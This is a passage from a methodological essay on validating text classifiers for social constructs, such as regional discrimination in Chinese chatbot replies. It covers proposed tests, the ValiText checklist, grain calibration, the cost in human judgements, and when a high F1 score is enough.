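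1. *Write a definition with boundary cases.* It should say how to label an accurate crime statistic about a province, a flattering stereotype, a stereotype that the writer quotes in order to reject it, and a refusal to answer. Two people who did not write the definition then apply it to 50 new boundary cases. If they often disagree, the definition is not ready and no later result will be easy to interpret. If they agree with each other and the classifier often disagrees with them, that counts against the classifier.

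2. *Collect labels from several groups and report their agreement.* At least three people from the provinces that the texts mention and three from elsewhere in China label the held-out texts without seeing the existing labels. It counts against the classifier if it matches 97% of one group's majority labels but only 80% of the other's. If people disagree a lot within each group, Deng and Ji should not describe the score as near-perfect accuracy about neutrality.

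3. *Split the data by source.* A large fall in F1 on texts from a chatbot left out of training counts against the classifier, unless relabelling shows that the original labels for those texts were faulty. So does a near-perfect score from a baseline that sees only length and punctuation.

4. *Test it on the texts it will actually score.* These are Llama's replies from several stages of training. It counts against the classifier if it misses more than one discriminatory reply in ten, or misses more of them late in training than at the start. It also counts against the classifier if annotators who rate neutrality from 1 to 7 give no higher average ratings to replies that it scores at 0.9 than to replies that it scores at 0.7.

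5. *Test paired wordings.* It counts against the classifier if harmless remarks about one province consistently score as less neutral than identical remarks about another, or if it treats rejecting an insult like making one.

6. *Compare bias with related and unrelated properties.* A panel rates the replies for bias and negative tone, and the researchers record each reply's length and whether it is a refusal. A classifier that follows tone, length or refusal as closely as it follows the panel's bias ratings has failed. If discriminatory replies are rare, the sample needs extra ones.

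7. *Have people rate a fresh sample after training against the classifier.* Suppose the classifier's average score rises by 19 points but the share of replies that people call neutral rises by only 3. Most of the apparent improvement would then be error. It would also be a bad sign if discriminatory replies became more common among those with the highest scores.

Deng and Ji would probably find problems and retrain the classifier. They would then need new texts for the tests it failed, just as they need a test set they did not use for tuning.

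### ValiText and grain calibration

Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) offer a more general procedure in *ValiTex*, a checklist for anyone who measures a social construct from text. In their earlier review of published papers, only 9% of validation steps came with a statement of the type of evidence they provided. The framework is now called ValiText, and in a 2024 tutorial of the same name, Birkenmaier calls validation "a necessary requirement for any text analysis".

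The checklist covers three types of evidence. Substantive evidence is the theoretical case for the measure, including its definition and the choice of data. Structural evidence comes from examining the model and its output, for instance by reading the texts with the highest scores and comparing errors across groups. External evidence comes from comparing the scores with independent information, such as human labels or real-world outcomes. Researchers also rerun the analysis with different settings to see whether the results change.

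For a classifier like Deng and Ji's, Birkenmaier and colleagues recommend 15 steps and list 14 more as optional. The only step they recommend under external evidence is comparing the classifier's output with human labels. Testing on edited texts, testing on related datasets and predicting outside outcomes are all optional. A researcher could therefore complete every recommended step without running the tests most likely to expose a shortcut, although reading the classifier's errors might reveal it.

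They illustrate the framework with a study of sexism on social media by Samory and colleagues, which they chose for its thoroughness. Samory's team based their codebook on psychological survey scales, used several datasets, and included sexist sentences they had minimally edited to make non-sexist. Yet in the checklist GESIS provides for this study, the only external evidence is the F1 score on human labels, and the entry for predicting outside outcomes is "Not provided".

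The checklist draws on a literature review and expert interviews, but Birkenmaier and colleagues do not test whether researchers who follow it end up with better measures. Completing it also takes time, much of it spent documenting and justifying decisions.

Pita objects that the substantive steps require researchers to argue that a measure should work, when they need to show that it does. The objection is fair for those steps but less fair for the framework as a whole, which includes empirical tests under its other headings. Pita's alternative, grain calibration, focuses on how a classifier reaches its answers. The researcher divides a construct into yes-or-no questions small enough for a language model to answer from the text, and the model must support each answer with a quotation. The researcher then combines the answers using a stated formula fitted to human labels.

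For discrimination against people from a province, the questions might be:

- Does the reply attribute a trait to somebody?
- Does it attribute the trait to people from the province as a group?
- Does the writer endorse the claim?

With each answer *c* equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, a suitable formula is

probability of discrimination = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*c*₁ + *b*₂*c*₂ + *b*₃*c*₃)])

Suppose the fitted values are *b*₀ = −6 and weights of 2, 2 and 4. A stereotype that the writer endorses gets a probability of 0.88, and one that the writer quotes and rejects gets 0.12. With *b*₀ = −3 and weights of 5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.91 and 0.90. The researcher could see from the last weight that endorsement hardly affects the probability, and would then check whether the model's answers to the third question are inaccurate or the human labels don't depend on endorsement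 either.

Pita has the researcher revise the questions until the weights make sense under the theory. It is also a warning sign if answers to questions that the theory separates always rise and fall together, or if the formula matches human labels much more or much less closely than a single direct question does.

This would reveal more about an error than an ordinary classifier does, but there is little evidence for it. Pita presents no original data and leaves the demonstration to a later paper. The main empirical support is indirect and comes from Matz and colleagues' study of speed dating, where breaking the task into parts roughly doubled the share of variation that the model's predictions explained. The same problem could also recur in each smaller question, because a model can answer it by a shortcut and still find a plausible quotation to support its answer.

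Grain calibration needs a theory that specifies the parts of the construct, so it does not suit categories that researchers develop while reading their data. Pita also considers it unnecessary for simple positive or negative sentiment, which a model can mostly judge from the words. Using grain calibration as a reward would be slow, because Deng and Ji's training would produce 56,000 replies (3,500 prompts, four replies to each, and four passes through the data), and three questions about each reply would require 168,000 answers. They could more easily use it to diagnose errors in a few hundred replies, and use the ValiText checklist to plan and document the rest of the validation.

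### Whether this is too expensive

A small team could reasonably object that it lacks the resources to do all this. Guerdan and colleagues lend this objection some support, arguing that advice about measurement tends to assume researchers can collect data to fit a definition, whereas data scientists often have to make do with existing data.

This constraint did not apply to Deng and Ji, who generated their own texts and labelled 3,000 to 4,000 of them. The main extra cost of the programme for them would be human judgements:

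| Step | Texts and raters | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from two groups | 300 held-out texts, six people each | 1,800 |
| Texts the classifier will score | 400 Llama replies, three people each | 1,200 |
| Ratings of tone | The same 400 replies, three people each | 1,200 |
| Check after training | 400 replies from each of two models, three people each | 2,400 |

That makes 6,600 judgements. If each took 30 seconds, which seems realistic for a short prompt and a reply of at most 50 words, they would take 55 hours. Writing 200 pairs of sentences would take another day or two, and splitting the data by source would need no new labels. Extra examples of rare cases would add to the total time.

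Finding raters from particular provinces and agreeing on a definition could easily take longer than the rating itself. Researchers would also have to repeat some of the work after every retraining. Still, the work is modest for a study whose main result is that a model became fairer.

A team with less money could start with the definition, the split by source and the paired wordings, since a classifier that fails these is not worth testing further. It could also make a weaker claim, such as that the classifier reproduces the team's labels on held-out texts.

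### When a high validation score is enough

Researchers disagree about whether matching human labels can ever be enough by itself. Birkenmaier and colleagues report that Grimmer and colleagues, in a 2022 book on text analysis, think a strong match with gold-standard labels might be enough. Birkenmaier and colleagues reply that such labels are very hard to obtain for social constructs, so researchers should always add other evidence. Both positions seem right for different uses.

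Suppose a historian has 50,000 newspaper articles and wants to know which ones mention a strike. Assistants label 2,000 random articles, and a classifier trained on 1,500 of them matches nearly all the labels on the other 500. The held-out articles come from the same archive as the rest, people rarely dispute whether an article mentions a strike, and the newspapers will not change in response to the classifier. A high F1 is therefore enough to justify using the classifier to label the remaining articles, though the historian should still check whether its error rates differ between newspapers or decades before comparing them.

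The same reasoning can apply to a contested concept if the researcher claims only to apply a published codebook, such as rules for labelling loaded language, to the rest of an archive.

A validation score is also enough for some uses in which people check the output. A moderator who reads every flagged comment will notice the false positives, so validation mainly needs to establish recall on that site's comments. A researcher can use the score to choose which of several classifiers to test further.

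Deng and Ji's classifier would be suitable for sorting more prompts and responses from the same chatbots, produced with the same instructions, as long as leakage did not inflate its validation score.
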